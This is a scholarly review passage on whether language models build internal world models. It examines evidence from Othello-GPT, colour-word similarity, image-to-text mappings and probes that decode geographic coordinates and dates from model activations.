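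For Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on synthetic games did well on both compression and distinction, and it played almost perfect games even when the researchers forced detours on it. The network trained on championship games failed to group together most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, and it broke down as soon as detours began. Vafa and colleagues remark that the older tests had rated the two networks about equally. This slightly overstates the case against those tests, since the championship network already made illegal moves far more often than the synthetic one.

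The championship copy's poor compression score may not be entirely a failure to track the board. Karvonen found that chess networks estimate the players' skill from their moves. If the order of moves carries information about who is playing, a network that predicts human play can do better by treating two histories differently, even when it tracks the position correctly. Move order in random games carries no such information. The failure under detours is harder to explain away, because the same rules determine which moves are legal after an odd move as after a good one. The clean interventions on Othello came from the synthetic copy, which passes these tests, so the evidence for a coherent board is good for that network but poor for the championship copy.

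Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to general language models, which brings the test closer to ordinary text. With three people and three seats, the statements "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only one possible arrangement, and "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3" leave the same one. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction. It is much older than today's leading models, so these figures are better evidence that a model can solve the puzzles while scoring poorly on these measures than that current models still do.

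Vafa and co-authors (2025) studied what a network carries over from the task it learned to a new one, using a model trained on the orbits of planets. According to *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometrics paper, the model predicted the planets' movements accurately but showed no understanding of Newtonian physics. This is perhaps not very surprising, because one can extend a smooth path from its last few points without any notion of force. Legal play in Othello requires more of a network, because the legality of a move depends on discs all over the board. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes more generally that different tests for a world model can give different results for the same model.

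The tests themselves are open to dispute. A language model gives almost every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each token in it more than 1%, though they also tried other cut-offs. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) argues that such thresholds are too sensitive and proposes a method without one, which uses adversarial sequences, or inputs designed to provoke mistakes. It also warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a world model is sound. A board decoded by a probe would be better supported as a model of the game if it also survived a search for bad cases.

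### A transcript that fixes its subject

All of these domains are easy to study because the record and the rules determine the state, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes of Othello. A list of turns through Manhattan likewise determines where the taxi is, given the map. Ordinary text does not determine the state of what it describes in this way, so a sceptic can accept every finding about Othello-GPT and still deny that it tells us anything about models trained on ordinary text.

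Suppose that two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, would produce the same text but differ in the property that M records. The right side of the world-model equation depends only on the text, so it has the same value for both states, while the left side has two different values. No probe or network can therefore satisfy the equation for both. Othello has no such pairs of states, but they are common in ordinary writing. For example, someone could write "The bakery on the corner is open" whether the bakery is open or shut. At best, a network could represent what the sentence claims, which would be only as accurate as the writer's information.

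Researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Setting the neuron to a fixed value changed the tone of what the network wrote. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the neuron as a model of the reviewer's state of mind, with human labels of the review's sentiment as the function φ from the world to M. But someone who labels a review works from the text. A paid reviewer who hated the product and an honest enthusiast could write the same words and get the same label. The labels therefore link the neuron to the tone of the review, and linking it to the reviewer's state of mind requires the further assumption that the reviewer is sincere.

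The Othello result is still not trivial, because a record of moves can determine a position without making it easy to find. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on pictures of the board as well as moves. The moves and rules already determine everything the pictures show, yet the results suggest that training with pictures improved both performance and robustness.

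Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, consider a related objection, that a model trained on game records learns only how symbols relate to other symbols, much as one might learn how "and" works from its role in sentences. They answer that games have "their own 'worlds'" governed by rules, and that pieces, positions and legal moves are not parts of language. They argue that a network trained to predict the next token in game records will do best if it learns to predict legal moves, and that the rules then supply a standard by which its states can be right or wrong.

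Against the objection as stated, this seems right. Whether D5 holds a black disc depends on how discs capture one another, not on grammar or word use. If the network's state has D5 as white after black opens with C5, the state is mistaken by the rules of Othello. But the answer establishes less than the word "world" may suggest. The world of a game contains only what its rules and record imply, as the world of arithmetic contains the answer to 7 × 8. A network that tracks such a world goes beyond the surface of its input, but only to facts that the input already determines. The answer therefore extends to chess and perhaps to arithmetic or the running of computer programs, but not to the latitude of Paris.

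In a later version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call games a special class, with a fixed set of objects and clear conditions for success. They expect something similar in general language models only in limited domains. In a blog post about the published paper, they say they hold this part of their argument "more tentatively" than the part about fine-tuning.

They also give a reason why prediction should push a network towards tracking the world. Each state of affairs can be described in many ways, so keeping track of the state takes less capacity than memorising the descriptions. The compression test checks whether a network has in fact reduced the capacity it uses in this way, and the championship copy of Othello-GPT mostly had not, even though every game it learned from obeyed the rules. The same reduction may be possible with ordinary text, but these results suggest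 that one should check for it in each model and subject rather than assume it.

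## Colour words, direction words and the match between text and image models

Ordinary text does not determine the state of the things it describes, but it may still reflect how those things relate to one another. Colour is a good test of this because psychologists have measured how similar different colours look to people, and a model trained only on text never receives a colour as input. If the similarities among its activations for "red", "orange" and "blue" roughly match the similarities among the colours, then text carries some information about how colours look.

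### Comparing spaces that share no coordinates

CIELAB, a standard colour space, gives each colour three coordinates for its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. A language model's activation for "red" may have a thousand numbers, and nobody knows in advance which of them, if any, relate to lightness or redness, so it makes no sense to compare the activation with the CIELAB coordinates number by number.

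Researchers therefore compare relations. Two maps of one town, drawn with different sides at the top, give every house different coordinates but agree about which houses are neighbours. Representational similarity analysis works the same way. It measures how similar the items in each pair are, separately in each space, and then checks whether the two spaces rank the pairs in the same order. Here is an example with four colours and invented numbers:

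| Pair | Distance in colour space | Closeness rank | Similarity of activations | Closeness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, orange | 30 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Orange, yellow | 40 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Red, yellow | 65 | 3 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Red, blue | 90 | 4 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Orange, blue | 110 | 5 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Yellow, blue | 130 | 6 | 0.50 | 5 |

There are 15 ways to take two of the six rows and compare which pair is closer. The two spaces agree on 12 and disagree on 3. Kendall's τ, a common score for agreement between rankings, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total, or (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated rankings score about 0 and reversed rankings score −1.

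The method does not require shared coordinates, but the researcher has to decide that the activation for the word "red" belongs in the same row as the colour red.

### Colour words in text-only models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the activations of three text-only models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) for colour words with the words' positions in the CIELAB colour space. They used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common colour words, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips given that name. They then put every colour word into the same template sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the resulting activations.

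BERT's best layer reached a τ of 0.24, RoBERTa's 0.19 and ELECTRA's 0.23. The averages across layers were lower, between 0.14 and 0.19. When the researchers shuffled the colours among the words, the correlation was no longer significant. The match was modest and came mostly from broad groupings. BERT put "violet" near "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black", as CIELAB does, but the order within such groups did not consistently match CIELAB's.

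Much simpler methods came close. FastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers learned from the words that occur around it, scored 0.23. Statistics on which words occur within three words of a colour term scored 0.17. Abdou and colleagues' claim that BERT captures the colour structure "markedly better" than simple models is fair for the co-occurrence statistics, but there is hardly any gap between BERT and fastText.

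They also trained a linear map from activations to CIELAB coordinates and subtracted the variance it explained on a control task with shuffled colours. The difference was between 0.76 and 0.78 for the three models at their best layers, and between 0.70 and 0.72 for the simple methods. These figures are weaker evidence than the τ values, although they look more impressive. The researchers represented each chip by a weighted average of the activations of the words people used for it, so a chip that half the people called "blue" and half called "green" got a point midway between the two words. The survey answers alone contain a lot of information about a chip's colour, so a linear map might do well even if each word had an arbitrary list of numbers in place of its activations. The control task does not test for this, because shuffling the chips' colours also breaks the link between colours and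 survey answers.

Warmer colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better on average than cooler ones such as blue and green, across models and types of context. Abdou and colleagues connect this to a 2017 study by Gibson and colleagues, which found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently across languages, meaning that a listener needs fewer guesses to pick out the right colour. The suggested reason is that objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured, while cool colours are more common in backgrounds. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this difference affects what people write and, through that, the models. Colour chips that people named less consistently were also harder to predict from the activations, which supports the conjecture, but the correlation was weak, between 0.12 and 0.17.

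Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" or "Black Death" matched the colour space less well, and those that modify a wide variety of nouns matched it better. The share of a colour word's uses in plain assertions such as "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference.

These results suggest that the match comes from how people use colour words. People use "red" and "orange" for many of the same things, such as fires and autumn leaves, so the two words appear in similar contexts. A model that tracks those contexts will give the words similar activations. The activations would still carry information about colour, since the contexts depend partly on how things look. But this explanation counts against the idea that a language model must have learned something about colours beyond how people use colour words. Abdou and colleagues claim only that some approximation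 of the structure of colour perception can be learned from text. They did not intervene on the activations, so their study tests whether models carry the information, not whether they use it.

### Prompting with examples

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a text-only model could attach a whole family of words to things after seeing examples for only a few of them. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. They put the examples in the prompt, without retraining the models, and added a new case to complete.

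Each colour example paired a name with an RGB code, three numbers that give the amounts of red, green and blue light. Each direction example paired a word with a small grid of 0s containing a single 1, so a 1 in the top right corner went with "northeast". The models were tested on a different part of the domain from the one the prompt examples covered. For example, a model might see examples of north, east and northeast and then have to name a grid that showed south.

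GPT-3 had probably met many RGB codes and their names in training, so Patel and Pavlick included a rotated version of each task. They turned the whole arrangement, so that "red" went with some other colour's code but kept its relations to "orange" and "blue". A walker who is told, wrongly, that east is north will conclude that west is south, and a model that relies on the relations between words should adapt in the same way. In a third version the researchers assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations. GPT-3's first answers were right this often:

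| Task | Original | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up and so on, in new grids | 45% | 44% | 16% |
| Compass words missing from the prompt | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours from a region missing from the prompt | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Colours held out at random | 42% | 41% | 14% |

Guessing at random among the eight compass words would be right 13% of the time, and the GPT-2 models mostly scored near that level on directions. The paper's main text reports that GPT-3 scored over 40% on colours. That figure matches its result when the held-out colours were chosen at random, not its result on the harder test, which held out a region of colours.

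The results with rotated colours make it unlikely that GPT-3 had simply memorised the codes. *Representation in large language models* takes them as evidence that GPT-3 had learned the structure of colour space, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that its colour representations may have nearly the same geometry as RGB space. But Patel and Pavlick did not look at GPT-3's activations. Their evidence is the names it produced, which depended heavily on the prompt. When they gave GPT-3 an RGB code without examples, it produced the right name 7.3% of the time.

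When GPT-3 names colours after 60 examples, the examples have connected its word "red" to a colour, and the test measures how far the model can extend that connection. Success shows that relations learned from text, such as that south is opposite north, are good enough to fill in missing cases. It also suggests that a text-trained model needs few examples to apply its words to a new kind of input. Success doesn't show that the words referred to anything before the prompt. The inputs were also still text, either a code or a grid of digits.

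Part of the colour result may have a simpler explanation. The scoring accepted "blue" for "navy blue" because it is part of the right name, and the prompt always contained the three primary and three secondary colours. A model could therefore score points by finding the code in the prompt with the nearest numbers and repeating its name. This strategy would also work on the rotated colours, because rotation preserves the distances between codes, but it would fail on the randomly named ones. Patel and Pavlick say that a rough sense of which numbers are close, which a model can get from text, may be enough to tell their colours apart. When they required the exact name, GPT-3 scored 19% on the original colours, 18% on the rotated ones and 8% on the random ones. The gap between the random colours and the other two still needs explaining, though all three scores are far lower than 42%.

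GPT-3 could not have produced "south" by copying the nearest example when the prompt contained only north, east and northeast, so the compass result is better evidence that it used relations between words. But anyone could learn such relations from a dictionary, and GPT-3 did not always combine them. When the examples covered only the four main compass points, it named "northeast" and the other combined directions correctly 12% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

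### Mapping images into a language model

RGB codes capture little of what seeing provides. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used real images. They connected GPT-J, a text-only language model with six billion weights, to a separate network that turns images into lists of numbers. They kept both networks fixed and trained only a linear map between them, using about three million captioned images. The map turned each image's numbers into inputs of the kind GPT-J normally gets from words, and GPT-J then continued the phrase "A picture of".

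The results depended on how the image network was trained. CLIP was trained on images with captions, NFRN50 on images that people had sorted into named categories, and BEIT only on images, by predicting hidden parts of them. Given a photograph of one of 50 kinds of animal, GPT-J named the animal correctly 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NFRN50 and 13% with BEIT. With an untrained image network, its accuracy was 0.4%.

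When GPT-J named the wrong animal using BEIT's input, its answer was on average about as closely related to the right animal as when it made errors using CLIP's input. However, BEIT's input did not help GPT-J answer questions about pictures. After four example questions, GPT-J answered 32% correctly with BEIT's input and 37% with no image.

Merullo and colleagues conclude that language and vision models learn similar conceptual spaces, but that the similarity to vision-only models is mostly limited to coarse perceptual concepts. I put less weight on the larger scores, those of CLIP and NFRN50, because these models learned from human words or categories, which may explain their similarity to a language model. BEIT avoids this problem because it learned from neither.

 

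The linear map learned from captions which words go with which images, so GPT-J's talk of seals and squirrels depends on the people who wrote those captions for its connection to pictures. Merullo and colleagues also point out that a language model that recognises a beach may mention a sandcastle whether or not the picture contains one, because the two often occur together in text.

### Rotating image space onto word space

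Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, allowed a more limited kind of map and drew a bolder conclusion. They averaged an image model's activations over many pictures of one concept, and a language model's activations over Wikipedia sentences containing the concept's name. With the image representations in a matrix A and the matching word representations in B, they looked for the R that makes

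‖RA − B‖

as small as possible, on condition that RᵀR = I. The condition means that R can rotate or reflect the whole image space but cannot stretch it, so all distances stay the same. If the two spaces had different shapes, no such R would fit well. This is Procrustes analysis. The researchers fitted R on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest.

For each held-out concept, they looked for its name among the words nearest to the rotated image point, out of 79,059 candidates. In the best pairing of models, the right name was among the nearest 100 words for 64.1% of concepts, among the nearest ten for about a third, and the nearest for about one in twenty. Random choice would put the name in the nearest 100 0.15% of the time, and representing words by their length and frequency alone did so 0.61% of the time. Larger language models did better, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling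 off.

Matching a picture to a neighbourhood of 100 words is coarse. For pictures of a student union, the nearest words included "community center", "training school" and "youth hostel". Names with several meanings scored lower. In the best pairing, the score was 57.2% for names with one meaning and 25.4% for names with four or more.

Li and colleagues argue that because language and vision models learn from independent data, only the world can explain the similarity between them. They conclude that "some level of referential semantics" emerges from training on text alone. But people wrote the text, chose the photographs and sorted them into named categories. The study averages the pictures within each category, which builds the human grouping into the image points. Words for things that share a setting also tend to occur in the same texts, and photographs of those things tend to look alike.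 The study's baselines don't include a simple co-occurrence model such as fastText, so it is hard to say how close one would come to the 64.1%.

Li and colleagues use their result to challenge a second thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a system learns from English text and many photographs, with nothing to link the two, and must then answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Li and colleagues say that the argument fails if one can align the text and image spaces with little or no supervision. They got well above chance with only 297 linked pairs, but every algorithm they tried failed with no pairs. An algorithm that started near the right answer could recover it, which gives them some hope that many random restarts would succeed. Until someone shows this, the result does not refute Bender and Koller's argument, because their thought experiment excludes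 all linked pairs.

### Whether larger models converge

Huh and colleagues (2024) generalised such findings into the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that neural networks become more alike as they grow, whatever kind of data they learn from, because they approach one shared representation of reality. Some supporters of learning from language alone have taken this to mean that text would be enough to learn that representation.

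Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, re-examined the evidence. The original test used 1,024 captioned images. For each image, it took the ten images a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions a language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many items appeared in both lists. For one pair of models, Koepke and colleagues found an average overlap of 13.5%, or 1.35 of the ten neighbours, where chance would give about 1%.

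With only 1,024 items to choose from, an item's nearest neighbour is often not very similar to it, and two models may agree that a car is closest to the only other car. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items instead, the overlap between vision and language models fell to 0.8%. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model might now find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps of 35% to 62% in searches of this size, so a larger search does not by itself remove agreement. The overlap between text and images also held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, however many items there were. Vision and language models thus agree on broad categories but disagree on finer distinctions.

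The claim that stronger language models match vision models better also held only in part. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. Recent models no longer followed the earlier upward trend when strength was measured by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, though the trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a separate problem. Larger models can score higher on similarity measures just because they are larger. According to the summary of their results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappears after a correction based on shuffled data, while the trend in shared neighbours remains. Models increasingly place the same items close together,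 but not at increasingly similar distances. Koepke and colleagues reply that the neighbourhoods in that study covered about 1% of the items, so the remaining similarity is still coarse.

One would also expect word co-occurrence to produce agreement on broad categories. A text model can group cars together because their captions share words, and an image model can do so because their pictures share shapes. Koepke and colleagues likewise say that overlapping internet data should produce a match at this level. Even with captions several hundred words long, they did not find a fine-grained match, which would have been harder to explain this way.

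Text and image models match only coarsely, which is evidence against a single shared representation. But the lack of a finer match doesn't show that a language model's states are only about text. A mechanic who sorts cars by make and a photographer who sorts them by pose would disagree about which two cars are most alike, even though both would be thinking about cars. The coarse match doesn't show that the model's states are about the things in the pictures either.

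## Coordinates of places and dates decoded from language models

Cities allow a more precise test than colours because surveyors have measured their locations and there are thousands of them. When researchers decode a city's latitude from a model's activations, they can calculate how many kilometres off it is. It is harder to determine what in the model the latitude comes from.

### Maps recovered from word counts

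Psychologists drew rough maps from text long before anyone probed a large language model. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, measured the similarity between the names of the 50 largest US cities by applying latent semantic analysis to newspaper articles. This technique gives two words a high similarity if they occur in similar passages. Louwerse and Zwaan then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The cities' positions correlated with their real longitudes and latitudes. A simpler method based on how often the names occur together gave the same result.

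Researchers can decode a map of places from a language model because people tend to mention neighbouring places together, as they do with Copenhagen and Malmö, which a bridge connects. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the text gave no absolute locations, so a map with north and south reversed fitted it equally well. A researcher therefore has to rotate and flip the map until it matches an atlas.

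The method also works for fictional places. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* notes that it can be applied to novels as well as news, and in 2012 Louwerse and Benesh used it to recover the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. A map drawn from text therefore shows that the text describes a consistent layout, whether or not the places exist.

### GPS coordinates and shared borders

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, looked for geographic information in the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They put the names of 249 countries and territories and 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants into short sentences such as "He lives in X". They averaged each name's activations over the last four layers and trained a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the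 names.

On cities the probe had not seen, its average error was 3,077 km for the larger BERT and 4,498 km for GPT-2, compared with about 7,000 km for the shuffled controls. An error of 3,000 km is roughly the distance from Paris to Cairo, so the probe often found the right part of the world but could seldom be more precise. Word2Vec, which like fastText has a fixed list of numbers for each word, had an error of 3,447 km, lower than that of every model except the larger BERT. With a small nonlinear probe, Word2Vec had the lowest error of all, at 2,612 km.

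Liétard and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from two countries' activations whether the countries share a border. It was right between 81% and 87% of the time for every language model and 85% of the time for Word2Vec, compared with about 50% for guessing. They concluded that the models had learned limited geography. But larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa usually did better than smaller ones, so it was unclear how well a much larger model would do.

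### Six datasets and a regression

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected names of places, people, works and news stories, each with a known location or date. The places range from the Caspian Sea to the Borden Avenue Bridge in New York, and the people from Cleopatra to Carl Sagan. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the Llama-2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights, and the smaller Pythia models. They saved every layer's activation at the name's last token.

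They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the activation for one name, and the matching row of Y gives its latitude and longitude, or its date. The second term penalises large weights, so the probe is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training names. The score, R², is 1 if the predictions on held-out names are perfect and 0 if they are only as accurate as always guessing the average.

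| Names | Number | What the probe predicts | R², Llama-2 7B | R², Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
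| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The probes' accuracy rose through the first half of a model's layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy. Scores for New York were low, probably because most of the places are obscure.

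### Coordinates or countries

A score of 0.91 for places doesn't prove that the model contains a map, because the coordinates come from the probe's training. The researchers give the regression the correct latitude and longitude of tens of thousands of places, and it finds whatever weights turn the activations into those numbers. Nothing in the model has to be in degrees, or even to vary smoothly from south to north.

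Suppose the activations contained one direction for being in France, another for being in Japan, and so on, with no information about position. The probe could still learn to output 46 degrees north for anything French and 36 for anything Japanese, and would place every city near the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that in this case the model would represent only which country a place is in, and only the probe would have learned the geography.

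Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated how well this shortcut would do on the same dataset. Assigning each place its country's average coordinates gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 models' scores. For historical figures, using only the century of death gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. A high R² over the whole world is therefore weak evidence that a model distinguishes the north of a country from the south. Reno would be a good test within the United States. It lies west of Los Angeles, but a probe that used only the state would place it to the east, because most of Nevada is east of most of California.

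Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the probe relied on separate country directions by leaving one country out of its training at a time. A probe that did so would have learned no location for the missing country. They measured proximity error, the share of places whose predicted locations fall closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, and leaving out a century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119.

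The probe tended to put a country left out of its training data in the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into ours. They concede that the result could also arise if the model represents places by their membership in a hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders. For example, it might represent a place as Mediterranean or Alpine. When Belgium is left out, French and Dutch cities remain in the training set, so a probe could place Brussels tolerably well just because its activation resembles theirs.

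Barenholtz also removed the neighbours, by leaving out a whole continent at a time. Every model and method then did worse than guessing the average location. Llama-2 7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its median error in longitude for places in the Americas was over 150 degrees.

This test is harsh because a linear probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate longitude across an ocean. Longitude also wraps around, so 180° east and 180° west are the same line, and a model whose internal layout curved like a globe would fail too. The result is stronger evidence against straight latitude and longitude directions that hold everywhere than against the model having any internal geography.

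### Fixed word vectors on the same names

Gurnee and Tegmark set aside the earlier work on word counts because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They attributed Liétard and colleagues' modest results to the small size of the models. Barenholtz responded by testing fixed word vectors on the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's data.

One method averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in a name. GloVe, like Word2Vec, has one vector per word, so it can't tell Paris in Texas from Paris in France. Another method used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. Neither method processes the name in context. On the held-out names that have such an article vector, the results were:

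| Source of the vector | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

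Barenholtz also looked at which words had vectors most similar to those of place names in each part of the world. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of places further south were closer to words such as "dengue". Together, these words sort places by region, though none of them is a coordinate.

The comparison weakens probe accuracy as evidence of a world model, since vectors that record only word associations reach an R² of 0.79. But these vectors match Pythia only on R², which depends mostly on the largest errors, and Pythia's typical error is about half as large as theirs. The article vectors also have an advantage that the language models lack, because Barenholtz matched each name to the right article in advance and the datasets come largely from Wikipedia and related databases.

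Another of Barenholtz's results favours the language models more than the paper's emphasis suggests. The ordinary probe on Llama-2 ordered places within a country poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz subtracted everything in the activations that a place's country could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also subtracted what the fixed word vectors could explain. The ordinary probe probably missed this finer information because differences between countries account for nearly all of the error it is trained to reduce. So most of the headline accuracy comes from sorting places into countries, but Llama-2's activations also carry some information about where in the country a place is.

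Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite Gurnee and Tegmark's finding as a case where researchers have yet to show that a world model is "learned" and not already there in the input. Barenholtz's figures give a partial answer. A probe on the input to Llama-2's first layer scores 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, and by layer 24 both scores reach 0.88. The model's processing therefore adds a good deal, though much of the gain comes from identifying the right country.

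### Changing the coordinates

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found some that tracked location and others that tracked time, across several kinds of names. One time neuron in Llama-2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. These neurons formed through next-word prediction alone, so they are better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe trained on supplied coordinates.

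They then set that neuron to a range of values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". Changing the neuron's value changed the predicted decade for a famous song, film and book. In other tests they set a neuron to zero and looked for the ten predictions that worsened most. With one location neuron set to zero, the model was far less likely to predict "Europe" at the end of a phrase describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. With the time neurons set to zero, the predictions that worsened most were mostly titles of songs and albums, which suggests that those neurons track the general character of an era at least as much as its dates.

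Gurnee and Tegmark call the neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses features of space and time. The experiment with the decades supports this for time, although it used only three works. The evidence for space is weaker, because none of these experiments changed a city's position on the model's supposed map, and "Europe" is a region rather than a coordinate.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried changing the locations of cities as decoded from GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, two models with fewer than two billion weights. They trained a probe for coordinates, then changed a city's activation in small steps so that the probe's output moved either towards or away from the true location. They gave GPT-Neo a prompt ending "is located in the country of" and checked the next word. Eighty steps towards the true location raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage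 points, while eighty steps away cut it to nearly zero.

The large drop in performance is less informative than the tiny gain, because pushing an activation far from its usual range may break a model for reasons unrelated to geography. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was tiny because the model was already near its best. That is possible, but the same result would also appear if the model ignored the coordinates and the intervention caused general damage.

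A targeted edit gets round this problem, as it did in Othello. The researchers moved Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires, and the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose while those for Japan and China fell. However, the scores came from a separate classifier trained on GPT-Neo's last layer, and GPT-Neo's final answer didn't change. The task was also to name the country, so changing only a "South America" feature would have had the same effect. Asking about distance, or which of two cities in one country lies further north, would better test whether a model uses coordinates.

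*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports clearer success with a different kind of space, the arrangement of objects in a described scene. The researchers added a decoded direction to the activations at the last token before the model answered. The model then named the intended position in 74.3% of cases, and in all 200 cases for "above" and "below". But the answer was itself a word like "above", so the edit may have worked partly by making that word more likely.

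So far, the second premise of the argument about content, that the model uses the information, is much less well supported for the latitude of Paris than for a disc on D5.

### The dispute over "world model"

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", and reported evidence for the latter. Chen and colleagues, writing two months later, report that critics dismissed the findings as mere statistical correlation. They also raise an objection to the term "world model". The computer scientist Yann LeCun uses it for something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its actions and plan accordingly, and a table of city locations does not let an agent do this.

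Gurnee and Tegmark concede most of this second point. They write that representations of space and time "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right" and call them basic ingredients of one. They conjecture, "but do not show", that these ingredients underlie a fuller causal model that the network uses for prediction. On Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's weaker definition, a static map could count as a world model, provided it was learned and affected the output.

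The complaint about statistics is harder to settle, partly because the two sides disagree less about the model than their language suggests. Gurnee and Tegmark expect the model to place a city by mixing the nearest points in a mesh of reference points at several scales, from large regions down to neighbourhoods, and they expect larger models to have finer meshes. Barenholtz found mostly coarse sorting of places into regions, with some finer order inside countries, which is roughly what an early version of such a mesh would look like. If the regions become small enough and the model represents which ones border each other, sorting places into regions differs little from having a map.

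A more detailed map would still leave open what it represents. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) warns that a match with the world may be a by-product of a match with something else that better explains what the system does, most obviously the pattern of words in the text. Barenholtz suggests testing models on places whose described location differs from what their names and neighbours would suggest. This would show whether a model goes beyond word associations, but a model that passed might still be following the description rather than the place.

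## Whether matching structure fixes what a state is about

Anders Søgaard, who worked on several of the studies of colours, pictures and places, trusts matches between a model and the world more than Williams does. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), he argues that such matches can give a language model's words reference.

Søgaard claims that activations match the world in their arrangement, not that the activation for "red" resembles the colour red. Training on text places "red" near "orange", and "Paris" nearer to "Brussels" than to "Tokyo", much as the colours and cities themselves are arranged. He expects this because modelling what a text describes takes less capacity than memorising the text. If the arrangements are similar enough, a simple map such as a rotation can take the activation for a word to roughly the right place among colours, pictures or locations. He concludes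 that the activation refers to what the map takes it to, provided that the match also helps to explain how the model does its job.

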